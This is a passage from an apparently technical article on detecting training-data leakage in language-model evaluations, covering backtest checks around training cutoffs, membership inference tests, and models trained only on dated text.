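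The formula applies only to squared errors. For next-token loss, the effect of the same pull depends on how surprising the token is. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1% to the "94" in the bank's headline. If w is 0.1, the probability rises to 10.9% and the loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 2.22, which is 52% of the largest possible reduction. For a token with a probability of 30%, the same w achieves 17% of the possible reduction. A faint memory of the bank's results can therefore noticeably lower the loss on the headline, even if the model could not answer a direct question about them.

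### How a fixed test text ages

Experiments with planted leaks show the effect on one model. But when evaluators track progress over the years, a test text that was new to the first model may be in the training data of the next.

Suppose an evaluator collects a set of headlines and uses it to test three successive models. The models predict text equally well, each with a loss of 1.0 on headlines it was trained on and 2.0 on others.

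| Model | Share of the test headlines in its training data | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 2.0 |
| Second | 10% | 1.9 |
| Third | 30% | 1.7 |

The record shows accelerating progress, although none of the models predicts new text better than the one before. Drawing the headlines at random doesn't prevent this. The leakage term can be zero for all three models because the target loss on that population of headlines really is falling, but that loss is no longer a good measure of the loss on new text.

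SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard test for new models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended another one. It discusses contamination in OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 as well as in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the tests that check the solutions were also flawed, so it is unclear how much of the rise in scores came from training on the tasks.

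The obvious remedy is to use newly published text for each evaluation, as Tan, Li and Shen (2026) do in *Uncheatable Eval*. Their July 2026 set has 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including news, English fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. They filter out very short or garbled samples and near-duplicates, and cut each sample to fit within 3,584 tokens under eight tokenizers, so that all models predict the same text.

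Their measure is the compression rate. A model that predicts a text well could be used to store it in less space, since probable tokens need shorter codes. The compression rate is the size of this ideal encoding as a percentage of the original file:

compression rate = 100 · (−Σ log₂ P(token)) / (8 · number of bytes)

The sum is the total cross-entropy loss in bits. Dividing it by the number of bytes corrects for differences between tokenizers, much as bits per character does in FreshBench. Among the 25 models in the main table, Google's Gemma-4-31B had the best average over all categories, at 6.00%, and a model with half a billion parameters had the worst, at 9.88%.

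New text makes leakage less likely, but this year's sample may be easier than last year's. Gemma-4-31B's rate is 3.16% on C++ code and 9.17% on English fiction, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst models. A change in the mix of text types could therefore easily be mistaken for progress.

An evaluator can avoid this by running the old models again on the new text, if their weights are still available. Tan and colleagues tested 80 models, some of them years old, on the July 2026 set. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, had a rate of 8.01% on the news samples, better than the 8.60% of the much newer Qwen3.5-9B. On Python code, the newer model did better, with 4.51% against 5.08%. So two evaluators with equally clean samples could disagree about whether models of this size had improved if one used news and the other used code.

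The July set may also contain leaked text. Tan and colleagues say that new text reduces the risk of contamination, but that a recent publication date doesn't prove a test set is free of it. A new encyclopedia page may reuse old paragraphs, and a new program may contain code copied from a popular library.

### Loss as a yardstick of progress

Unlike Uncheatable Eval, OpenAI's loss record uses the same held-out company code for every model since GPT-3.5. Web crawlers can't ordinarily reach private code, so it is much better protected than a public benchmark. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs, summarised an earlier discussion by OpenAI staff of GPT-4.5's pretraining. According to the summary, the team tested the model on an internal code repository that it had deliberately excluded from training. This second-hand account covers only one model, but it is consistent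 with the description of the current test text as held out.

Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham at the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses using OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

There is no evidence that leakage contributed to either trend, and a rough calculation shows that it would be a poor explanation for the faster one. GPT-4o's loss on this code was about 0.904. Suppose that training on a file lowered the loss on it by 0.5. To produce the faster trend without any progress, an additional 31% of the test code would have to enter the training data every year, which is unlikely to happen by accident when a company deliberately holds the code out. An additional 4.4% a year would be enough to produce the slower trend, so anyone who wants to measure such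 slow progress with a fixed text has to keep almost all of it out of the training data.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. A model that OpenAI's president described in those terms appeared around March 2026, close to the break. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but prefers this explanation unless a better one is found.

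The measurement has some weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI acknowledges the amount of held-out data is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blog's author doubts this but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. If it doesn't, the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 aren't comparable with the later ones. But the change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

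A fixed text can also favour newer models because their training data resemble it more, even if the data contain none of it. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the recipes and public corpora of different years, from 2019 to 2025. Because the corpora differed, they compared the models on ten benchmarks of easy questions rather than by loss on a fixed dataset. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Raschka suggests that some future gains in pretraining may come from working out how much code to put in the training data. If a developer adds more code, the loss on held-out code will probably fall faster than the loss on news. The model would then be better at predicting code, but not necessarily at predicting other text.

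Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published in response to OpenAI's, also uses the company's own code. Because each company tests on different text, the levels can't be compared, only the slopes, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. The same summary lists some models whose loss is a bad guide to what they can do:

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
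|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index, probably because o1 and o3 went through much more reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

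In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress the loss does not measure. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). The estimate was nearly the same whether the test text was code, web pages or other pretraining data. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models.

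Pachocki proposes a loss limit, where a company pauses at a certain loss until it can monitor its models well enough. If developers adopted limits of this kind, leaked test text would make a model look more advanced than it is and force the company to stop too early. The company would then have a good reason to keep the text out of its training data, whereas a leak on an ordinary benchmark makes its model look better. It would also have a reason to make the loss look higher than it is. Kaplan warns that developers can change the measured loss through the way they set up training or format the test, and no check for leaked text would catch that.

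## Telling leakage apart from recent knowledge

Evaluators usually check for leakage by comparing a model's results on questions from before and after its stated cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier questions, they suspect that it trained on the answers, but a model that never trained on any of the answers can show the same gap.

A model's forecasts can get worse with time after its cutoff even without leakage. A model with a cutoff of 31 May has recent information about the spring, which helps it predict June more than December. Later questions may also be harder, as Sarkar and Vafa warned, or cover different topics, such as more sport. Next-token loss can also rise over time without leakage, because new names and phrases keep coming into use after the cutoff.

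### A check that fails on clean questions

Zhang and Stadie tried the check on questions where it should have found nothing. They used 1,646 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that had resolved between July 2024 and July 2026, and asked five leading models for probabilities. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. They scored each forecast p by how far it improved on c, the forecast of the prediction market or forecasting site:

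score = (c − o)² − (p − o)²

Here o is the outcome, 1 or 0. Comparing the model with the crowd removes some of the effect of difficulty, since hard questions make the crowd's forecasts worse too. Zhang and Stadie then split each model's questions at the median resolution date and subtracted the average score on the later half from the average on the earlier half.

Four of the five models had statistically significant gaps, from +0.044 to +0.061. An auditor would have flagged all four for leakage, although every outcome came after the stated cutoff. These gaps are about as large as the 0.063 that the leaky twin in the planted-leak experiment gained from 64 documents per question.

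The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of +0.017, which wasn't significant. Its cutoff is in January 2026, so its questions covered only a few months. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that period, the gaps shrank to between +0.001 and +0.017. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on how much time the questions cover. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, which is plausible, but any slow change would produce the same pattern. For example, the crowd may have become more accurate, which would lower the models' scores on later questions.

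### Why scores alone can't measure leakage

Zhang and Stadie's theorem that a backtest's scores can't determine the inflation has a short proof. Let m be the model's average loss on questions from before the cutoff, and m₀ its average loss on the same questions without leakage, so the inflation is m₀ − m. The theorem assumes that leakage doesn't raise the average loss and that questions from after the cutoff have no leakage. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, m₀ can then be anything from m to 1, so the inflation can be anything from 0 to 1 − m.

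To prove this, choose any number t between 0 and 1 and suppose that, before the cutoff,

m₀ = m + t(1 − m)

After the cutoff, let m₀ equal the observed loss. The value of m₀ always lies between m and 1, so it is a possible loss, and the inflation, t(1 − m), is never negative. Both assumptions therefore hold. Because t affects only how the model would have done without the leak, the observed forecasts and outcomes are the same for every t. As t goes from 0 to 1, the inflation takes every value from 0 to 1 − m. Scoring more questions therefore doesn't help estimate t, although it improves the estimate of m.

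Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.16 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Leak-free loss before | Leak-free loss after | Inflation before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency only | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Leakage only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Harder questions before the cutoff, and more leakage | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Equal scores before and after the cutoff are just as ambiguous. The theorem is this strong because it assumes nothing about how the leak-free loss changes over time. An evaluator who can justify a restriction on that change can estimate how much leakage inflates the scores.

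### Exposure without a decline

A model can also show no decline after its cutoff even though it trained on the sources of the earlier questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 1,643 questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers posted to arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. Developers commonly train on such papers, so the usual reasoning predicts lower scores on questions from papers posted after the cutoff.

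The eight models they tested showed no such decline. In physics, all eight did better on the later papers, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Across both subjects, scores rose by an average of 2.19 points (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the results as independent even though the models answered the same questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the questions easier.

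The result changed with fill-in-the-blank questions, which were made from the same papers by removing five key terms from each abstract. On 400 papers, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers dated after their cutoffs. These differences are small enough to be chance, but three other models declined by 3.5 to 5.3 points on abstracts from an earlier benchmark.

Rewording questions had a similar effect in other tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear decline on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming contest problems, but the decline disappeared after a language model reworded the problems without changing the solutions. On multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia, rewording reduced GPT-4o-mini's decline from 7.6 points to 5.0 and turned GPT-4's 1.0-point decline into a 2.8-point gain.

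Rewording can make a question easier or harder, but this should affect old and new questions about equally. The gaps were most likely smaller because the models had partly relied on the exact wording of older questions.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if a training document were given slightly more weight. They chose 40 papers from the training data and ranked a sample of 10,000 documents by their influence on each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. The difference may partly reflect similar wording, since a fill-in question repeats most of the abstract.

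The researchers don't claim that a model without a decline is free of contamination. Their generated questions mostly test whether a model can work through a derivation, and training on the paper may not help much with that. Next-token loss on an original document is closer to the fill-in test because knowing the exact words lowers the loss. A flat result on generated questions is therefore only weak evidence that a loss measurement is free of leakage.

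### The drop in WorldReasoner

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, found a large difference in the expected direction. They gave models 120 forecasting questions without search tools, then, for each model, removed the questions that had opened before its cutoff. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy on all 120 | Questions removed | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on removed questions |
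|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 69.2% | 65 | 52.7% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 65.0% | 52 | 54.4% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2025 | 60.0% | 52 | 52.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Jan 2025 | 67.5% | 12 | 66.7% | 75% |

Chi and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence of memorisation, though they acknowledge that a cutoff is an imperfect guide to what a model contains. Removing the questions is a sensible precaution, but the drop doesn't measure memorisation. A question that opened before the cutoff may have resolved long after it, and most questions in the benchmark resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, later than any of these cutoffs. The models were also supposed to forecast as of the midpoint of each question's period. For a question that ran from June 2025 to February 2026, the midpoint is October, so GPT-5.4 could legitimately use everything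 it had learned up to August.

The early questions may have been easier. Gemini 3 Pro got 67.5% of all 120 questions right, nearly as many as GPT-5.4, although only 12 had opened before Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff. Comparing the two models on the 65 questions removed for GPT-5.4 would be more informative than comparing GPT-5.4's scores on different sets of questions.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

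Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate leakage. One, known in economics as regression discontinuity, compares questions that resolved just before the cutoff with questions that resolved just after it. Recency should change little in those few weeks, but the outcomes in the training data stop at the cutoff. If h is the leak-free loss at that date and L is the reduction from leakage just before it, then

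jump = loss just after − loss just before = h − (h − L) = L

This comparison requires that, without leakage, the model's loss would change smoothly across the cutoff. If the benchmark switched to harder questions in the same month as the cutoff, the evaluator would mistake the switch for leakage. The stated cutoff date must also be right, and there must be enough questions dated before and after it.

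The jump measures leakage only at the cutoff, where it may be unusually small because the training data contain little about the last few weeks. The jump also shrinks when outcomes are nearly settled before they become official, as in an election with decisive polls, because a model can legitimately predict them just after the cutoff. To estimate from the jump how much leakage inflated performance on average over earlier years, an evaluator has to extrapolate the leak-free loss backwards. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with programming data, the sign of the correction depended on the curve they fitted.

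### Comparing with a matched clean model

The other method, difference-in-differences, uses a second model that didn't train on any of the outcomes. Its change in loss from the earlier to the later questions shows how the change looks without leakage. With "after" and "before" relative to the cutoff of the model under test,

inflation = (loss after − loss before for the tested model) − (loss after − loss before for the clean model)

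Suppose the tested model's loss rises from 0.16 on the earlier questions to 0.22 on the later ones, while the clean model's rises from 0.20 to 0.22. The estimated inflation is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, so the tested model's corrected loss on the earlier questions is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. This estimate assumes that without leakage both models' losses would change by the same amount. The models needn't be equally good, because a constant difference between them cancels out.

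A model that meets both requirements is hard to find. To be clean on questions from before the tested model's cutoff, the second model needs an earlier cutoff, so its knowledge is out of date for much of the period in which the tested model's is fresh. If its accuracy therefore falls more slowly than the tested model's would have without leakage, the method counts the tested model's recent knowledge as leakage. If its accuracy falls faster, the method can hide real leakage. Evaluators can compare the two models' trends on questions that are new to both, but they can't observe what the tested model's earlier trend would have been without the leak.

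### What the estimates show

Zhang and Stadie checked the jump method on their twin models, where they had planted the leak and chosen the cutoff date, April 2026. A positive jump means better scores before the cutoff.

| | Leaky twin | Control twin |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after gap | +0.053 | +0.001 |
| Jump within 90 days of the cutoff | +0.052 | +0.012 |

A false cutoff 120 days earlier gave −0.014, so the method found the leak at the right date. But it overstated the benefit of the planted outcomes, which had improved the scores by only 0.024 per question on average. The leaky twin's lean towards "no" barely hurt its forecasts before the cutoff but made later ones worse, so the jump combined a gain from remembered outcomes with harm to forecasts of new ones. Zhang and Stadie attribute 0.025 to memory, 0.015 to the change in the lean's effect and 0.012 to the control twin's own jump.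 None of the three is statistically significant by itself.

They then looked for jumps in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff, and the estimates ranged from −0.051 to +0.034. The test could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.053 to 0.111, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed a leak the size of the planted one. The comparison models also have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have trained on many of the same outcomes. Subtracting their scores would then have removed some of the leakage.

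The matched-model method gave similar results for five models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with GPT-5 as the clean model. Qwen3.5's gap shrank from +0.060 to +0.020, and none of the five had significant positive inflation. Replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the Qwen3.5 estimate to +0.055, as expected from a poor match, but the interval runs from −0.028 to +0.151, so this is only weak evidence that the mismatch caused the increase. Zhang and Stadie placed the boundary in July 2025, but Qwen3.5's cutoff is known only as "2026". If the model had trained on outcomes from both sides of the boundary, the method would detect only the difference between the two sides.

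Zhang and Stadie's one detection among the newer models came from a cleaner comparison, between GPT-5.5's forecasts of past events and forecasts from GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 stored by ForecastBench. Those models submitted the stored forecasts before the outcomes were known, so the forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its cutoff of 1 December 2025 than in the 90 days after (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

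This is fairly good evidence, but it depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. At dates without a cutoff, the same kind of comparison gave jumps of up to 0.048 in either direction, including a significant one of +0.030 in April 2026. The stored forecasts were also made at varying lengths of time ahead. Limiting them to 10 to 75 days ahead raised the estimate to +0.108 but left only 31 questions from before the cutoff. GPT-5.5 probably does benefit from leaked outcomes in a backtest, but it's uncertain by how much. This isn't surprising, since its developer never said that outcomes from before December 2025 were absent from the training data.

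The clearest results are for models with earlier cutoffs. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 percentage points higher just before its October 2023 cutoff than just after it, relative to models with later cutoffs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff in April 2024, the difference was 9.5 points. Neither model had a significant difference at the other dates tested. When Zhang and Stadie extended the test to models with cutoffs later in 2024, they did not clearly detect leakage, and GPT-5 had a significant difference of −11.9 points. Leakage that helps a model can't explain a negative difference. The comparison models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, which violated the test's assumption that success rates would change equally without leakage.

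### If later text did enter training

Both methods assume that nothing from after the cutoff leaked. This may be a reasonable approximation for a backtest, but someone who tests a model on post-cutoff documents is trying to find out whether anything leaked, so they can't assume the answer.

Let L₋ be the reduction in loss from training text just before the stated cutoff, and L₊ the reduction just after it. If the loss without that text is h on both sides, then

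jump = (h − L₊) − (h − L₋) = L₋ − L₊

The jump now measures only the difference. In the running example, suppose h is 2.0 for headlines from around 31 May and training lowers the loss on late-May headlines by 0.2.

| What the developer trained on after 31 May | Loss, late May | Loss, early June | Jump | Leakage in early June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 2.0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Some of June's news | 1.8 | 1.9 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
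| As much as for May | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| More than for May | 1.8 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The more post-cutoff text the developer added, the smaller the jump at the cutoff and the cleaner the model appears. A jump of zero could mean that training had no effect on either side of the cutoff or the same effect on both. The matched-model estimate has the same flaw, because it equals the average leakage before the cutoff minus the average after it. If these are 0.05 and 0.02, the method estimates leakage at 0.03, and the corrected score is still too good by 0.02.

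An evaluator can also look for a jump in loss at later dates. If the developer's added news stops abruptly on 30 September, the loss should rise there. For GPT-5.5, moving the boundary 30 and 60 days past the stated cutoff gave jumps of +0.037 and +0.005, almost exactly what a single cutoff on 1 December would produce. This is some evidence that the stated date is about right, though the intervals are wide. The search works less well if the later text thins out gradually, as it usually would, because the loss then has no abrupt rise. Trying many dates also makes a chance jump more likely.

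When Zhang and Stadie used only questions from March to July 2026, all five models' gaps disappeared together. They argue that the documented cutoffs can therefore be trusted, because a model whose training data extended well past its stated cutoff would still have shown a gap. This doesn't follow for older models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a stated cutoff of September 2024. If OpenAI had trained it on news up to spring 2025, its training data would still have contained no outcomes from March 2026 onwards, so its gap would have disappeared anyway.

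For a model with fixed weights, the release date is a safer boundary than the stated cutoff because L₊ is zero after it. The evaluator can compare the model's loss on headlines written between the stated cutoff and the release with its loss on headlines written after the release, and use an older model to account for changes in difficulty. Suppose the tested model's loss is 1.90 in the first period and 2.00 in the second, and the older model's is 2.05 and 2.08. The tested model's loss rose by 0.07 more. Some of this could be leakage, but the tested model also had fresher knowledge of the first period, while the older model's knowledge was already out of date in both. The larger rise is therefore a reason to suspect leakage but doesn't prove it.

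### Testing documents for membership

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest test classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Researchers usually measure success by the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random text that was in the training data above a random text that wasn't. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

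*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 such tests on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so the answers could be checked. It matched the training texts with texts outside the training data by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best tests had an average AUC of only 0.68. One of these, Zlib, compares the loss with the text's size after ordinary file compression, to correct for repetitive texts being easy to predict. On pretraining data, Zlib's AUC was 0.59, and the average for the tests that needed no labelled examples was 0.55.

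These figures are too low for identifying individual leaked headlines. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines leaked, and the test's scores follow two normal curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.59. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the clean headlines would flag 45 of them and only about 9 of the leaked ones. Pooling the scores helps, but under the same assumptions, reliably detecting a 10% leak would require roughly 15,000 headlines and another 15,000 known to be clean.

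Training data is much easier to detect in some kinds of text than in others. The better tests had an average AUC of 0.88 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), compared with 0.62 on general web pages and 0.50 on academic papers. The web pages appeared in the training data nine times on average and the GSM8K problems only six, so repetition doesn't explain the difference. A test's success on a mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will work on news.

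Many earlier tests looked more accurate than they were because the two groups of texts differed in date. The WikiMIA benchmark uses Wikipedia text from before 2017 as training data and text from after 2023 as text the model was not trained on, so a test can succeed by recognising old text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) warns that a 2024 update of the benchmark probably has the same flaw, because the update changed the dates but not how the texts were collected.

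Shi and colleagues measured the effect of such mismatches by choosing the training texts without matching them. This changed the AUC of individual tests by as much as 0.42. A mismatch doesn't always make a test look better: on a collection of mathematical web pages, a test based on perplexity improved by 0.29 while Zlib got worse by 0.31. They also trained a classifier that used only the words of each text and had no access to the model. If such a classifier can separate the two groups, a membership test may be detecting the same differences in wording. On their matched data, the classifier's AUC was within 0.02 of chance.

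Tests that use more compute can do better. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that strong tests can succeed on pretrained models, and that larger models aren't necessarily more vulnerable. Stronger tests typically use reference models, which show how hard a text is for a model that didn't train on it. An outsider could use an older model as a rough substitute, but it would lack the newer model's recent knowledge, so that knowledge would again look like evidence of training on the text.

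Ludwig and colleagues tested headlines and bills with exact completion, which misses texts that a model trained on but can't recite. In the OLMo 2 experiments, two tests that prompted the model to complete or recognise a text each had an average AUC of 0.49.

To test whether July headlines leaked, an evaluator would ideally compare them with other July headlines known to be absent from the training data. Outsiders rarely have such headlines, and headlines from after the model's release differ in date, which is also the problem with WikiMIA. A developer could solve this by withholding a random half of July's headlines, along with any copies, before training and later publishing the list. The two halves would be equally recent and difficult on average, so a lower loss on the half used in training would show the effect of training on those headlines.

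## Models trained only on dated text

Researchers who can't get a list of withheld documents from a developer can train a dated model themselves, from scratch, on text that demonstrably predates its cutoff. If every training stage uses only such text, later documents meet the independence condition, however the evaluator picks them. The model also hasn't trained on paraphrases, translations or follow-up reports of later news, so its measured loss is a clean-model loss.

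Training only on dated text prevents leakage only if the dates are right, the tuning data contain no later information, and the choice of training documents doesn't reflect hindsight. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) kept only texts that a quality classifier from 2024 scored above two. Even if every text that passed dates from 1998, the classifier may have given higher scores to articles that agree with what people now believe. The effect is probably small, because the classifier selects for educational writing and not for forecasts that came true.

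### ChronoGPT-Instruct

ChronoGPT is a series of 26 models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, each with 1.55 billion parameters. The corpus for the first model has only 7 billion tokens of web pages, news and scientific papers. He et al. trained on it about ten times over, which gives the roughly 70 billion training tokens they usually cite. For each later year, they continued training the previous year's model on new text, which totaled 65 billion tokens by 2024.

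This method saves compute, but it makes dating errors more serious. A 2005 article misdated to 1995 would appear about ten times in the first model's training, and the next five models would inherit what the first one learned from it.

To make the models follow instructions, He and colleagues tuned them on three public collections, starting with short, simple tasks. The collections comprised 1,097 examples from a textbook, 67,136 generated with GPT-3 and 356,886 from Tülu 3, a large set of requests and answers. They first removed code and text in other languages. In the screening described earlier, they instructed GPT-4.1 to reject doubtful or low-quality examples and rate its confidence in each verdict from 0 to 10. They kept only the examples it accepted with a confidence of 10.

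All 26 models share this tuning set, including the one with a 2024 cutoff. Filtering for content that predates 2000 is usually enough for tests on news, even though the examples themselves are newer, because later headlines tend to mention something that reveals their date. But a headline reporting that a long-established bank earned 94 cents a share against an estimate of 97 could come from any year, and the filter might let it through. A self-rated confidence of 10 also doesn't measure how often GPT-4.1 was wrong. If it was wrong about one accepted example in a thousand, about 425 examples with later content remain.

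### What the validation can detect

He and colleagues looked for leaks by prompting every model to complete sentences about the past and the future. One set of prompts covers six US presidential elections from 1992 to 2024. Each prompt lists three presidents with the years they took office and leaves the next name blank. Another set covers six events: the Enron scandal, SARS, the 2008 financial crisis, the Brexit referendum, COVID-19 and the release of ChatGPT. The researchers took the model's most probable next tokens as its answer.

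The models got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right within their cutoffs, and none right after them, so He and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of leakage. Sorting the same answers by how the cutoff year compares with the year of the event shows how sensitive the test is.

| Model's cutoff year | Events correct | Presidents correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event or election | 0 of 76 | 0 of 73 |
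| Same year | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Any later year | 74 of 74 | 67 of 78 |

All four mistakes about events within the cutoff came from models whose training text ended in the year of the event. Two of these are understandable, because ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022 and the Enron prompt mentions a law that Congress passed in 2002. But the 2020 model was trained on text from the whole first year of the pandemic and still completed the COVID-19 prompt with "Spanish flu". None of the five models with a cutoff in an election year named the winner, although each had nearly two months of text from after the vote. So a leak of a few weeks of news would probably go unnoticed.

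The zero hits in 76 also look stronger than they are. If these were 76 independent trials, we could be 95% confident that the true hit rate is below 3.9%, since

1 − 0.05^(1/76) ≈ 0.039

They aren't independent, because they come from six prompts and a chain of models that each start from the previous one. If we count only the six prompts as independent, the limit rises to 39%.

Even that limit applies only to correct answers, not to leaked text. Suppose the previous year's model had been trained on as much leaked text about each event as the event-year model legitimately had. At the observed success rate of two in six, the chance of missing all six events would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, so the test can't rule out even a leak of that size at the usual 5% level. It does rule out a bulk error, such as training on the wrong year's files, because the models with a later cutoff got every event right.

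Famous events are the most likely to appear in misdated pages, so it is reassuring that no model predicted them. But a model that fails to predict COVID-19 may still have learned one bank's earnings from a misdated page, and the earnings matter more for a test on financial headlines.

Tuning may also hide knowledge. The untuned ChronoGPT models named 77 of 78 past presidents correctly, but the tuned models with cutoffs from 2015 onwards all answered "George W." for the 2008 election. Tuning could hide a leak in the same way, so it helps that He and colleagues also tested the untuned models. Those gave four correct answers for dates after their cutoffs. The 2017 to 2020 models named Donald Trump as the president taking office in 2025, but they also named him for 2021, so they were probably repeating a familiar name from the prompt.

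Measuring probabilities would make such tests more sensitive. On a poster about their DatedGPT models, Yan and colleagues plot the probability of "Joe Biden" after a sentence about the winner of the 2020 election, for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. The model with a 2020 cutoff gives the name a probability of 38.3%. In an earlier model, a rise from 0.01% to 1% could reveal a leak even if the name were still far from being the most probable answer. But some rise would be legitimate, because Biden was a well-known candidate before the vote.

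### DatedGPT and PIT

Yan and colleagues trained each of the twelve DatedGPT models from scratch, so an error in one year's data can't pass to the next model. Training took about 2,000 GPU hours per model. The team sorted pages by crawl date instead of publication date, which is less reliable.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, by Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), describes a larger family of models called PIT. The researchers train the main version in a single pass over a trillion tokens of web text in date order, saving a copy at the end of each year of data. They call the dates in their corpus publication timestamps, but Yan and colleagues, who use an edited version of the same corpus, call them crawl times. Crawl times would be safer against leakage.

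| | ChronoGPT-Instruct | DatedGPT | PIT-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.55 billion | 1.3 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Yearly cutoffs | 1999–2024 | 2013–2024 | 2013–2024 |
| Pretraining tokens | About 70 billion for the 1999 model | About 100 billion per model | 1 trillion by 2024 |
| Each year's model | Continues from the previous year's | Trained from scratch | Saved during a single run |
| Tuning data | Existing examples with pre-2000 content | About 60,000 pairs per year, made from that year's pages | Existing examples judged "timeless" |

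The tuning data are the weak point of PIT. Kelly and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to remove examples containing facts that could become outdated, which left 89% of the examples. This is the wrong criterion, because a fact that never becomes outdated can still date from after the cutoff. Their prompt gives "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example to keep, although this version of the web programming library came out in 2022. The tuned PIT model for 2013 may therefore contain facts from nearly a decade later. Most of the examples are mathematics, code or formatting tasks, so the effect on a test about news is probably limited, but the tuning method doesn't guarantee that the models are free of leakage.

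Limiting DatedGPT's tuning pairs to the vocabulary of their source pages doesn't seem to make them worse for training. When Yan and colleagues tuned the base PIT model for 2024 on these pairs, it averaged 44.0% over seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the version that Kelly and colleagues had tuned.

Yan and colleagues checked the pretraining data by measuring perplexity on company headlines from each quarter between 2013 and 2024. For the 2020 model, perplexity stops falling around 2020 and then rises steadily, and they report the same pattern for every cutoff year. They take this as confirmation that the models never saw later text. It shows that most of the training text predates the cutoff, but a small share of later pages would hardly move the turning point, as with the Wikipedia test described earlier.

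Other models have older cutoffs. StoriesLM, a 2024 family trained on historical news, has a cutoff of 1963, while talkie's is 1930 and TypewriterLM's is 1913. Researchers can test these models' forecasts against decades of known history, but the models are of little use for tests on modern companies.

### The cost in capability

Dated models are weaker than ordinary ones of a similar size. He et al. compared ChronoGPT-Instruct with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small and now old chat model from Alibaba, on the AlpacaEval instructions. An automatic judge picked the better of two answers, and the win rates were corrected for answer length. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time. ChronoGPT-Instruct's win rate was 12.6% with the 1999 cutoff, 13.2% with 2005, 16.2% with 2010 and 16.8% with 2024.

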